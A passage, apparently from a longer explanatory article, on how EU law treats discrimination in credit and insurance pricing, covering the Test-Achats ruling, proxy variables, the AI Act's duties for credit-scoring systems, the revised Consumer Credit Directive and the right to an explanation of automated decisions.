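European law still covers unintended effects. It distinguishes direct discrimination, which is openly based on a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, where a neutral practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. In the 2011 *Test-Achats* case, Europe's counterpart to *Manhart*, the EU's Court of Justice ended the use of sex in insurance pricing from December 2012, even where the statistics were accurate.

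Chhun and colleagues report how the European Commission applied that ruling to proxies. Insurers may charge more for powerful engines, even though men drive more of them, because engine size is directly related to risk. They cannot charge tall drivers more, because height is relevant only as an indicator of sex. By that reasoning, a lender may use savings, but it would be harder to justify the part of their weight that comes only from their correlation with gender.

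The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Their providers will have to examine training and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act does not prescribe a fairness measure. These duties will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them.

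The revised Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026. Lenders must assess consumers using relevant and proportionate information about their income, spending and finances, and may not use social network data. When the assessment is automated, the consumer can ask for human intervention, an explanation and a review. Chhun and colleagues point out that consumer credit rules mainly protect people from loans they can't repay, whereas the AI Act focuses more on creditworthy people whom a lender wrongly refuses.

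Data protection law also gives people a right to an explanation. In February 2025, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice suggested that a company could explain an automated decision by telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation could tell Ruth how much more she needed to save, but it would not be a test for discrimination.
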